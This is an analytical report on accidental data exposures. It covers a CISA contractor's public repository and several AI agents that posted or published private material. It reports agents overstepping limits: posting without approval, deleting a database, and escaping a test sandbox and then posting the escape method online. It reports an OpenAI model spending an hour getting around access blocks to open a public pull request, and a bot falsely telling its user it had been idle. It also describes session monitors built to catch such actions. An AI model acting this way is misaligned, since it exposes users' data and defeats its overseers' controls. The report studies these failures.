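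GitGuardian identified the leak as CISA's on 14 May and reported it to a vulnerability coordination centre, but received only an automatic reply. The next day it contacted Krebs and reached CISA directly, and the repository went offline a few hours later. The contractor had created the repository on 13 November 2025, so it was open for 183 days. But Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding leaked keys, told Krebs that the most serious secrets seemed to have been added in late April 2026.

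By 13 May, GitGuardian's automatic system had sent nine emails to the contractor who made the uploads. The Stack reports seven attempts in two months, but GitGuardian's own count is probably more reliable. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in July that CISA had ignored the nine alerts. That may be unfair to the agency, because GitGuardian sent them to the contractor, and it is not clear that anyone else at CISA saw them.

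The cloud keys stayed valid for another 48 hours after the repository was taken down, and a key that gave full access to the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations still worked on 20 May. GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories, which security companies and criminals watch. Ayrey writes that his team reconstructed the deleted repository from public records of this kind.

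CISA's July post-mortem concluded that "leaked credentials were not used outside of CISA's environments" and that no customer or mission data was exposed. Caturegli, an outsider, used the credentials to get into three of the agency's cloud accounts, so the first claim can be true only if it means that nobody used them on other organizations' systems. It does not rule out intruders in CISA's own systems, although the agency says it had the logs it needed to investigate.

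### Did the contractor know it was public?

On 22 May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) wrote that the contractor had "intentionally published" the keys. The best evidence for this is that the contractor switched off a default GitHub setting that blocks people from uploading passwords and keys to public repositories. Someone who turns off a protection for public repositories has good reason to suspect that their own is public. The reason for suspicion would have been stronger if the setting had first blocked an upload. The emails from GitGuardian were a further warning, if the contractor read them.

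There is also a good deal of evidence that the contractor exposed the files by mistake. Caturegli told The Stack that the contractor made more than 200 uploads in six months and seemed to be using the repository as a scratchpad or to copy files between two computers, maybe without realizing it was public. Guillaume Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher who raised the alarm, called it an individual's mistake. He also found the contractor's own travel documents among the files, which someone leaking secrets on purpose would be unlikely to include. And someone who wanted strangers to find the files had no obvious reason to put "Private" in the repository's name.

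According to CISA's post-mortem, the contractor copied the files to a personal account "for the purpose of creating cloud infrastructure autonomously". The post-mortem does not establish who the contractor thought could see them.

The contractor most likely chose to put the files on GitHub and to turn off a setting that was in the way, without realizing that anyone could read the result. "Intentionally" describes those two choices well, but there is too little evidence to say that the contractor also meant to make the files public.

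Checking who could see the "Private CISA" repository would have been easy and, if the exposure was a mistake, would probably have prevented it. GitHub shows a repository's visibility on its web page, and the contractor could also have tried opening the address in a browser without logging in. One check on the first day would have been enough, unless the setting changed later. But the repository's name suggested that it was private, and the contractor's routine had caused no trouble so far. Two hundred successful uploads can make a repository seem safe, even though they show only that uploading works.

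If the contractor did know, a look-up would have changed nothing, and only a barrier could have helped. After the incident, CISA used monitoring software on users' computers to limit their ability to upload to public repositories. Such a limit would not stop a determined person, but it could well stop someone who was copying files home for convenience. Adam Boileau, co-host of the security podcast Risky Business, argued in comments quoted by KrebsOnSecurity that no technical control can solve the problem when somebody decides to use a personal account, but this seems too pessimistic.

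### Drafts that were public unless someone said otherwise

A few weeks before Private-CISA was discovered, the AI company Anthropic also exposed files, though no misleading name was involved. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that anyone could read close to 3,000 files connected with the company's blog, although the company had never published them on its news or research pages. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the material at Fortune's request.

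Many of the files were unused logos and banners. Others described a new AI model that Anthropic had not announced and a private retreat for the heads of large European companies. One image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic described the material as early drafts and said it did not involve customer data or its core systems.

According to Nolan, Anthropic kept the content for its website in a central store, where every uploaded file was public unless someone set it to private. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the set-up of the content management system that runs the website. This is compatible with a public default, because the error may have been that nobody changed it. Anthropic also said that its AI tools had nothing to do with the problem.

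The word "unpublished" probably misled people here, as "Private" may have misled the contractor. An employee would not find a draft on the website, but the store that held the drafts had separate access rules. Anyone with some technical knowledge could get a list of its files and download them without logging in. That made the drafts more exposed than files behind an unlisted link, because an outsider did not need to get a link from anyone.

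The default also affects what has to be checked. If each uploader had to remember to make each file private, the company needed thousands of correct decisions and would get no warning when one was missing. Requesting a single draft from a computer outside the company would have revealed the problem for all the files. If the company had then changed the default to private, a forgotten setting would at worst have left a picture missing from a public page.

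It is also becoming riskier to leave files openly readable and rely on nobody looking for them. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can automate the search for such files and pick out patterns in their names that a person might miss. An obscure address once gave a careless uploader some protection because searching by hand was tedious.

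## AI assistants that posted private information to a group

In October 2026, Shane Mac, chief executive of the start-up XMTP Labs, wrote on X that an AI agent had posted his bank balances in his company's work chat on Slack. Since August, Mac had been using Grok Bot, an always-on agent from Elon Musk's AI company, which has gone by the names xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

He found out when an employee sent him a screenshot as a "heads up", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The post showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a building project at home, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the project was a gym in a barn and that the breakdown included even the drains for its septic tank. The message had gone out under Mac's own name.

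### Two bots that Mac thought were separate

Mac had set up two agents. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his work Slack. "I thought I had things set up as separate, personal and work," he told the newspaper.

Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relays a report by the German technology magazine t3n, adds that the finance bot's job was to write a monthly summary and send it only to Mac. That bot had no access to Slack, but it and the other bot could communicate. Other executives could read the post for about two hours.

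The balances may have passed through a shared computer. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the agents' use of one cloud computer, and *What Is Grok Bot?* (Digital Matters, 2026) describes Grok Bots as sharing a single persistent computer with a browser, files and a terminal. One bot can save a report there and another can open it. The bots might instead have passed the text in a message. In either case, Mac had separated the bots' connections to outside services but had not separated the bots from each other.

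Mac gave two explanations that seem to conflict. He first said that nobody had prompted the post and that these agents are now "proactive". In a follow-up, he said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Both could be true if the instruction was the standing order for a monthly summary, since that order would not have mentioned Slack.

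The dates fit this reading. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that the company announced the bank connections on Saturday 26 September. By 7 October, Mac had written that the leak happened "last Thursday". If he linked his accounts through the new feature, the leak happened on 1 October, a natural day for a monthly report to run.

Heute also reports that the other bot chose the executives' channel for its report because one bot had the title "CFO". A chief financial officer's figures normally go to the other executives. Nobody has published logs that would confirm this account, but if it is right, a label that Mac had chosen worked much like the word "Private" in the name of the CISA contractor's repository.

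Checking the audience would have been easy here. Only one person was meant to see the report, so any channel with a second member was the wrong place for it, and Slack lets connected programs with permission list a channel's members. Matching names is a poor substitute for that check. In another case in the Journal's article, Meta's agent Muse was handling the guest list for a birthday party and treated two invited children as one person because they had the same first name. Mac's bots could have avoided the problem by storing the exact address of his private chat once and using it every month.

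The membership list would have helped only if the posting bot also knew that the figures were personal. If the finance bot handed over a file called a "financial audit" without saying it was for Mac alone, six executives could have looked like the right audience.

Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, and he has switched off his personal connections for now. Whether a fix works depends on the cause. Matching channel names more accurately would prevent a mix-up between two chats, but it would not stop one bot from passing private figures to another. Digital Matters reports that the bots are supposed to wait for approval before sending or publishing. If that rule applied to Mac's bots, either it failed or someone approved the post without noticing where it was going.

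### What read-only access prevented

According to PYMNTS, Grok connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a service that links apps to banks, and does not receive the user's bank credentials. It can read balances and transactions but not move money. The Journal's article describes a woman whose shopping agent, from another company, spent her store credit on a bikini she says she never approved. Mac's agent could not have spent his savings that way because it had no ability to move money.

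When an agent reads a bank balance, it copies the number into its working text, where the bank no longer controls it. Read-only access limits what the agent can do to the account, but where the balance can end up depends on the agent's other permissions, such as permission to post in Slack.

If an agent can read m sources and write to n places, information can travel by m × n routes. An agent that can read a bank account, a private mailbox and a calendar, and can write to Slack, email and shared documents, has nine routes. Making the three sources read-only leaves all nine open, because the agent only needs to read a source to pass on what it contains. Removing the agent's permission to write to Slack closes three.

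Mac's arrangement would have been sound if the bots had been isolated. Once they could exchange text, they had their combined permissions, and together they could pass information from the bank to Slack, which neither could do alone.

The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally, as Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the one being ripped off by your AI agent is you* explains. The untrusted content matters because an attacker can plant instructions in it. Mac's leak needed only private data and somewhere to post it, so filtering out malicious text would not have prevented it.

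The leak was more confusing because the assistant posted as Mac, so his colleagues could not tell from the name that a program had written the message. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a different product, which the company had launched for shared use on 28 September. Each Team Bot has its own name in Slack and keeps separate context and memories for each user. A bot's name on the post might have helped colleagues recognise the mistake sooner, though they would still have read the balances.

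### The bot's apology

Mac angrily told the bot that it had posted his personal checking account to the executives' channel. The bot replied, "That's on me — checking Exec Team now and deleting it if it's still up." It also wrote, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period." These replies are text that a language model generated in answer to an angry message, not the findings of an investigation. They repeat Mac's accusation and add an apology, so they are not evidence of why the post went there.

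Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports a case found by NewCore, a security company. Two employees' Grok Bots tried 31 times in five days to reach services such as email, Slack and GitHub without their owners' approval. One employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot had promised to stop offering them. The attempts resumed the next morning.

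When the employee asked about this, the bot said it had been idle overnight. NewCore knew this was false because its staff's agents connect to other services through a gateway, which had recorded and blocked every request.

The model that gave the employee the false answer may not have been lying, because it may have had no record of the requests to check. The requests came from a background feature that looks for work without waiting for a message, and these runs did not appear in the chat history, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. NewCore develops gateways of this kind and benefits from showing that they are needed, but it reports that Grok Bot's maker confirmed where the requests came from.

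The same feature might explain Mac's remark that the agents are "proactive", though nobody has connected it to his case. The feature is on by default, but about a week after NewCore contacted the company in November, a setting appeared that lets administrators turn it off.

A language model may agree with an accusation simply because agreement is a likely reply to it. Its confession is therefore weaker evidence than a person's, since people rarely admit to things they didn't do. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. Asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given."

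PocketOS staff could check whether the rule was in the agent's instructions and whether the database was gone. They could not check the agent's claim in its reply that it had disregarded the rule, rather than lost track of it or failed to recognise the command as destructive. An agent's account of its own error is useful mainly as a lead. An investigator could have used the mention of "Exec Team", for instance, to decide which channel's records to open first.

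### An unrequested answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026, an agent at Meta caused harm by posting a message that contained no private information. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications and an incident report seen by The Information.

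The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* reports that the employee who acted on the answer had also asked the question. The Verge does not confirm this, but it is plausible, since that person had the problem to solve.

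The agent was supposed to show its analysis only to the engineer, but it posted the analysis where everyone on the forum could read it, and the advice was wrong. If the advice had been right, the post would have been a small breach of procedure, and perhaps a welcome one. If the agent had shown the advice only to the engineer, the engineer might have spotted the error. The engineer might also have missed it and posted the answer anyway, though The Verge notes that it is unclear whether they planned to share it. Posting without approval therefore removed one chance to catch the mistake.

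Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". He said that a person could have given the same advice, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed it had known better or made other checks. He also pointed out that a footer marked the answer as coming from a bot, and that the employee's reply showed they knew this.

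Clayton is right that the agent did not change any permissions itself and that the person who did could have tested the advice first. But posting on a forum is an action, and nobody had asked the agent to do it. Readers could see from the footer that a program had written the answer but, as far as Clayton describes it, not that the engineer who ran the program had never approved it, so they could reasonably have assumed that a colleague had checked it. Meta's defence relies on human checks, but the agent posted the answer without the first of these, the engineer's approval.

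Checking who could read the forum would probably not have stopped the agent, because the readers were Meta employees, who were all allowed to see technical advice. The agent needed to determine whether "analyse this question" included permission to post an answer on the forum, and it could not have learned that from a membership list.

The employee who followed the advice changed who could read sensitive data, apparently without realising it. They could have discovered the exposure by checking whether an account that should not have had access could open the data. Meta says nobody mishandled any user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reports the company's statement that there is no evidence anyone exploited the access.

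### Three lawyers in one thread

In July 2026, a ChatGPT user wrote that they had asked it to email three lawyers for quotes, and that it had put all three in one thread. This is one person's post, so it shows little about how often such mistakes happen.

The user meant to contact all of the lawyers, but the harm came from letting each one see who else had been contacted. If one of them replied to all with a price, the others could adjust theirs. People ask for several quotes so that each bidder has to guess what the others will charge. The NHS trust's email about an art competition also revealed its intended recipients to one another.

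Counting the recipients would not have caught the mistake, because there were three, as the user had asked. Three is too few to trigger a warning about large lists, and a warning about outside recipients would not have helped, because all the lawyers were outsiders. "Email three lawyers" can mean one message or three, and only the purpose of the request shows which. ChatGPT needed to work out that people asking for quotes want separate messages.

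An agent can also misjudge what to tell a single, known recipient. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Meta's Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without telling the seller. Buyers often learn a seller's address, but normally after the seller has agreed to a time and decided to trust them. Muse needed to ask the seller for that agreement, however much it knew about the buyer.

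### The meeting assistant at the hospital

A transcription tool sent notes about hospital patients in Ontario to a list that nobody had drawn up for that purpose. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the province's privacy regulator, described the incident in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The letter is an official account, but it relies on what the hospital reported, not on a separate on-site investigation.

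A physician left his job at a hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for a recurring meeting, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation, so the meetings kept appearing in his private calendar. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, a tool that can join video meetings, transcribe them and send out summaries, and it gained access to that calendar.

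On 23 September, the physician's tool followed the link in the old invitation and joined the hepatology rounds, a meeting where liver doctors discuss patients. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician himself had not attended the rounds since leaving. The tool recorded the meeting without notice, then emailed a summary with access to the full transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients discussed.

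The hospital told the 65 people on the email's recipient list to delete it, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. Hannay (2025), in *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info*, reports that some of the recipients should not have had access to the information.

The email contained little that was new to doctors who had been at the meeting, though a written record is easier to forward than a conversation. The disclosure to people who had left the hospital was more serious. Otter.ai, the company behind the tool, was also a hidden recipient because it held the recording. The hospital asked the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete it, but he did not respond. The regulator said the hospital should have contacted the company itself.

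The organiser could have found the physician's name by reading the invitation at any time in the previous fifteen months. The doctors at the meeting might have noticed an extra participant, if the tool appeared in the list. The tool was less able to check. It could have identified a personal address as external to the hospital, but former employees may still have had hospital addresses, and an outside program has no staff directory to check them against.

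The hospital discovered the recording through the emails. If the tool had sent its notes only to the physician, far fewer people would have received the patients' details, but the hospital might not have learned that a former employee's software was joining its meetings.

Some of the hospital's remedies would probably not have stopped this incident. It blocked AI transcription tools on its own network and told staff to remove them from their devices, but this tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there. The regulator addressed the cause more directly by recommending that the hospital check that departing staff lose their calendar invitations, and that it use a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant. A host who doesn't look carefully could still admit a participant with a former colleague's familiar name.

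### Who chose the recipients

| Case | Who or what chose the destination | What went wrong with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Mac's bank report | An agent, apparently misled by a name | Only Mac should have received it |
| Meta's forum | The agent, which replied where the question was | Only the engineer should have seen it at first |
| Three lawyers | The user chose the people, and ChatGPT put them together | The recipients could see one another |
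| Hospital rounds | Automatic sharing, using an inherited invitation list | The list included people who had left |

When an agent picks the destination, as Mac's did, the best time to check who will see the message is just before sending, because the agent may pick a different destination next time. At Meta, the engineer could have avoided the need for this check by using a version of the agent that could read the forum but not post to it.

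When a default setting determines who receives something, changing that default can protect every user, as it could have with Anthropic's drafts. A transcription tool could send notes only to the account holder until they choose other recipients. It is unclear whether the physician had turned on automatic sharing or just left it on, and he may never have considered who would get the notes.

Inherited lists are harder to fix because they were once correct. The hospital's organiser had a good reason to invite the physician while he worked there. An invitation also gives someone permission to attend a meeting, which is narrower than permission to receive its transcript. Even an up-to-date invitation list could have included staff who had missed the rounds and had no part in treating the seven patients.

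## AI agents that published code and images online

An agent that posts information on the open web can expose it to anyone, not just to the colleagues who would see it in the wrong work chat, and the agent's owner may never learn who read it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed three cases in which their models had put internal material on outside websites: a piece of code, a research result, and pictures that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

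Outsiders cannot read the agents' logs in any of these cases, so they must rely on the companies' short summaries. The companies have some reason to play down embarrassing incidents, though they could also have chosen not to disclose them.

### Between private and public

A gist is a small page on GitHub that holds one or more files, usually code. Programmers use gists to share scripts without setting up a repository. Public gists appear in GitHub's listings and search results. Secret gists don't, but anyone with the address can open them, so a programmer who wants only certain colleagues to see a file needs a private repository.

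GitHub generally makes a new gist secret unless its author asks for a public one. But a program can request either kind, so the default doesn't determine which kind an agent will create.

Image-hosting sites offer unlisted links too, when they leave the address of an uploaded picture out of their galleries.

| State | Who can open it | How a stranger might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | People the owner has let in | Through someone who has access |
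| Secret gist or unlisted image | Anyone with the address | A forwarded link, a log file or a lucky guess |
| Public gist or repository | Anyone | Search, listings or feeds of recent changes |

The chance of guessing a working address depends on the address's length. If an image host uses seven characters, each one of 62 letters and digits, there are 62⁷, or about 3.5 trillion, possible addresses. If the site holds 3.5 billion pictures, about one random guess in a thousand will open somebody's picture, though the guesser can't choose whose. With twenty characters, there would be about 7 × 10³⁵ addresses, too many for guessing to work.

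Even a long web address does not keep a page private once a search engine has found it. In July 2025, conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT appeared in Google's search results, and some of those people evidently had not realised how widely they were sharing them. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025), the feature had led people to share private information by accident, and OpenAI withdrew it.

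### An internal file in a gist

Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists several incidents from testing and internal use. In one, an earlier version of the model was preparing "a code-related artifact" for someone at the company and posted it as a "public-facing GitHub gist against the user's intent".

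Anthropic doesn't disclose what the file contained, how long it stayed online or whether any outsider opened it. The leak probably happened between 24 February 2026, when Anthropic first made a version of the model available for internal use, and 7 April, the date of its report.

Even whether the gist was public or secret is uncertain. "Public-facing" suggests a public gist, but elsewhere in the same report Anthropic describes some websites as "hard-to-find, but technically public-facing", which would also fit a secret gist. Very few people may have read the gist if it was secret. A public gist probably required the model or its tool to select that setting, which would make the choice harder to explain as a default that nobody noticed.

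Anthropic also doesn't report what the model knew about who could open the file. "Against the user's intent" could mean that the model disobeyed an instruction to keep the code inside the company, or that the user didn't think such an instruction was necessary and the model failed to work out for itself that internal code should stay internal.

Anthropic's heading for the incident, "Recklessly leaking internal technical material", does not establish whether the model checked who would see the material. In a footnote, the company explains that it uses "reckless" loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore a safety limit that is either explicit or common sense. It generally does not use the word to describe the model's reasoning or how the model weighed the risk.

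When earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it, Anthropic researchers examined the model's internal activity for evidence of what it was aware of. They found patterns associated with concealment. Anthropic does not report doing this for the gist, and nothing suggests that the model tried to hide it.

The model most likely used a gist because it had a file to hand over and a gist is a quick way to turn a file into a link. Programmers routinely do this with code that isn't confidential, and a model trained on their habits could easily copy them. This explanation fits Anthropic's general conclusion that the incidents were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal.

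If that is what happened, the model may not have needed to look anything up. An agent has to check a distribution list to find out how many people are on it, but outsiders with the link can open any gist on GitHub's public site, and a model that can create a gist almost certainly encountered that fact in training. The model apparently didn't use it. Looking up the setting might have brought the fact to its attention, and so might routinely checking before any upload whether the file has to leave the company.

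A second incident in the report is easier to interpret. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to break out of a closed computer system and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email. That email completed the task, but the model also posted details of its escape method on several obscure websites, which Anthropic calls an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

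The model probably understood that other people could open those pages, since a demonstration needs somebody who can see it. It may have chosen obscure sites to limit the number of readers, or they may have been the ones it could reach. Either way, it misjudged who should have the information. Details of a working break-out are useful to attackers, so publishing them, even on a page that few people will find, is much riskier than emailing them to one researcher.

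Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all in earlier versions, but doesn't say how many involved publishing something. It considers the final model greatly improved but warns that these tendencies do not seem to be completely gone.

### A research result that should have stayed on Slack

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave the contest to an unreleased model that can work on one problem for a very long time.

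OpenAI's model did well. At each step of training, a program adjusts a language model's internal numbers by an amount that depends on a value called the learning rate. Contestants usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of training, which they call a cooldown. OpenAI's model developed a new cooldown, PowerCool, which follows a power-law curve and brought a significant improvement.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions told participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to change the files in a repository. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, whether or not the owner accepts it. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour getting past restrictions that OpenAI had put in place to block outside access, then opened pull request 287.

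The audience was evident, because the contest is public and its participants submit pull requests so that others can read and test them. If the model had checked the repository's visibility setting, it would have found that the repository was public, as a contest entry should be, and would have had no reason to stop.

It should have been easy for the model to work out which instruction took priority. The contest's instructions were sensible directions for ordinary contestants, not a planted trap, and the organisers knew nothing about OpenAI's arrangements. The people who set the task had given a narrower rule, and the word "only" meant the model could not follow both instructions by posting in two places.

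A more charitable explanation is that the model lost track of the Slack instruction. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long periods of work, and that training them to remember made them better behaved. It does not connect this finding to the pull request, but the model could plausibly have forgotten an instruction from the start of a long session while still being able to reread the contest's instructions in a file.

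Forgetting doesn't explain the hour, though. Even if the model no longer had the Slack instruction in view, it kept running into a block on outside access, which was good evidence that OpenAI didn't want it on GitHub. It might have mistaken the block for a technical fault, but then it should have reported it, since nobody had asked it to find a way around. Its behavior is better described as disregard than as not knowing who would read what it published.

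Earlier models had been less persistent. OpenAI writes that they did not find a way around the restriction and gave up "on the PR part", which suggests that they had also tried to follow the contest's instructions despite the Slack rule. If so, earlier models had the same weakness, but the restriction prevented it from causing harm. It was also harder to notice because a failed upload draws much less attention than a successful one.

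OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. Before restoring limited access, it made changes including a monitor that follows a whole session, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits, and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed ones minor but published no numbers.

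A monitor like this suits the pull request because it could compare the model's actions with an explicit rule. Anthropic's gist would have been harder for the monitor to judge if the user had never mentioned where the file should go, because it would have had to infer the same unwritten limit that the model had missed.

### Six records that cite a closed request

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request. On GitHub, closing a request signals that nobody will accept it, but the discussion and proposed code normally stay readable. Removing the page would not have helped much, because other contestants had already seen and used the idea.

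OpenAI lists six later record submissions in a footnote, all of which cite request 287. They needed 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 training steps. The record fell by 140 steps, or a little under 5%, from the first to the last, though PowerCool was probably not the only cause.

One of the six came from another company's AI model. Prime Intellect, an AI company, was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest. Opus read the request, built the discoveries into its own entry and credited the source. An agent's audience on a public site therefore includes other agents, which may read a page soon after it appears and use its contents.

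Leaks rarely leave such clear evidence of who read them, because someone who copies a password from a public page doesn't say where they found it. Speedrun contestants, however, have good reason to credit each other. The six entries still give only a minimum number of readers, since other people may have read the request and never submitted anything.

The consequences were mild. The contest gained a useful technique, and OpenAI later described the episode openly. But the same events would have been serious if the result had been a trade secret or a security flaw, because the response, though quick, came too late.

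### Images from ChatGPT users

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent user images to outside websites. The disclosure was in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its page about a review of its agents' past behaviour. The review began after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

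PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* quotes OpenAI's update, which said the company had identified "53 instances to date" in which user-provided images had gone to image-hosting sites "as links that weren't publicly listed". Headlines reported 53 images, which may be right, but Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say whether one instance could involve several images.

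The number may also grow. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company is checking its records, working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident. It also reports that the vast majority of the training and evaluation data that agents sent to outside services did not come from users.

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI's agents posted images online that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. These people had not opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their data, and copies of their images then became available to agents in the company's research environment. Mills calls the incident the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

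It is unclear why the agents uploaded the pictures. They were using outside services at the time, and one of these may have accepted images only as web addresses. An agent with a file on its own machine would then have had to upload it to a hosting site to get a link. This is a guess, but it would explain the choice of hosting sites, and it would mean that the agent had only a program in mind as the reader.

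The real audience would have been larger. The hosting company and any service that fetched the file through the link also had it. Anyone who found the address in a log or a saved copy of the agent's work could open the picture too.

By checking who could open the link, the agent could have learned that it worked for anyone, since image hosts normally explain this. The check would have been unnecessary under a simpler rule that data users have provided for training should not go to outside hosts, however well they hide the link. OpenAI wrote that sending it there was "not an appropriate use of this data".

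The agents may not have known that the pictures came from users. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes account details from data before training, then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. This protects users, but it also removes some of the clues that a picture is somebody's private property. A holiday photo without a name attached can look much like a stock photo, unless something else in the file or folder shows where it came from.

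### What OpenAI could remove, and whom it could not tell

OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to take down most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest when it announced the leak. It would not say when the agents had posted them, but Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that the company said the incidents happened before it introduced new safeguards, more than a month before the announcement. Any image still online at the announcement had therefore been open to anyone with the link for over a month.

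Mediafax also notes a warning in OpenAI's documentation that outside services may apply their own retention rules to data sent to them. The hosts may have records of how often people opened each link, which would be the best available evidence of how far the pictures spread.

OpenAI did not notify the people whose images had leaked. It told PetaPixel that its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the users who had provided them. It had deleted the account details before training, so it had no record of whom to notify.

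OpenAI deleted the links between training images and accounts, which reduced the harm a leak could do but left the company unable to tell the victims about one. If it had kept the links, an agent or an intruder could have leaked them as well.

The anonymity also protects less than it may seem to. OpenAI can't tell who uploaded a picture, but a neighbour might recognise a face, a house or the letterhead on a document. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details, according to Constantin. OpenAI declined to say whether any of the images showed real people. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that some may have been AI-generated, which the company did not rule out.

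PetaPixel reports that OpenAI would not explain how it knew the images came from users if it couldn't connect them to accounts. Both claims could be true, because a company can record that a file belongs to a collection of user uploads without recording who uploaded it.

OpenAI might still be able to find some of the owners by comparing the leaked pictures with those stored in people's chat histories. That would mean searching the images of many users who had nothing to do with the leak, and the company's mention of its privacy policy suggests that it has ruled this out.

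Users have no obvious way to find out whether they were affected. They can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" to keep OpenAI from training on their data in future, but this will not remove a picture that an agent has already posted.

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless an administrator agrees, so those customers were mostly safe from this leak. But Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI research organisation Transluce, told Mills it was plausible that an agent working for a company could reveal sensitive information it had access to. A rule about training data would not prevent this, because the agent would get the information directly from its user.

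The wider review also found that agents had republished public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, on other websites. These posts exposed nothing private, so checking who could see them would not have revealed a problem. OpenAI calls unwanted posts on other people's sites "agent spam" and lists it as a separate harm, because the posts may alter information there and leave someone else to clean up.

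### Leaked passwords in AI-assisted code

These cases show how agents can publish things by mistake, but not how often they do. GitGuardian, the company that reported the "Private CISA" repository, has figures that seem to give a rate. They count secrets (passwords, access keys and similar credentials) in public code on GitHub.

According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, GitGuardian found nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits (saved sets of code changes) made with AI tools, notably Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' commits. The OECD's text is an AI-generated summary that does not represent the organisation's official views, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond these headline numbers.

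For a comparison like this, a program first searches each public commit for text that looks like a credential, and then somebody separates the commits made with AI from those made without it. The summary does not explain how GitGuardian separated them. Claude Code normally adds a line to its commits that names it as a co-author. These lines would be easy to count, but users can turn them off. If GitGuardian relied on them, it would have counted some AI-assisted commits as human ones, which would probably make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

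GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large and rising numbers. The company scans an enormous amount of code and its alerts about the CISA contractor were correct, so its commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the numbers. But that interest does make it important to know how the company counts, for example whether the total includes expired keys and dummy passwords from tutorials.

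The 34% rise can't simply be attributed to AI, because the number of secrets would grow if people published more code, even if everyone were as careful as before.

AI-assisted commits may be larger, which could explain the doubled rate, so the rate doesn't show that agents ignore who can see a repository. If every 100 lines of code have a 1% chance of containing a secret, a 100-line commit leaks one 1% of the time and a 200-line commit about 2% of the time, although the code is no more careless line for line.

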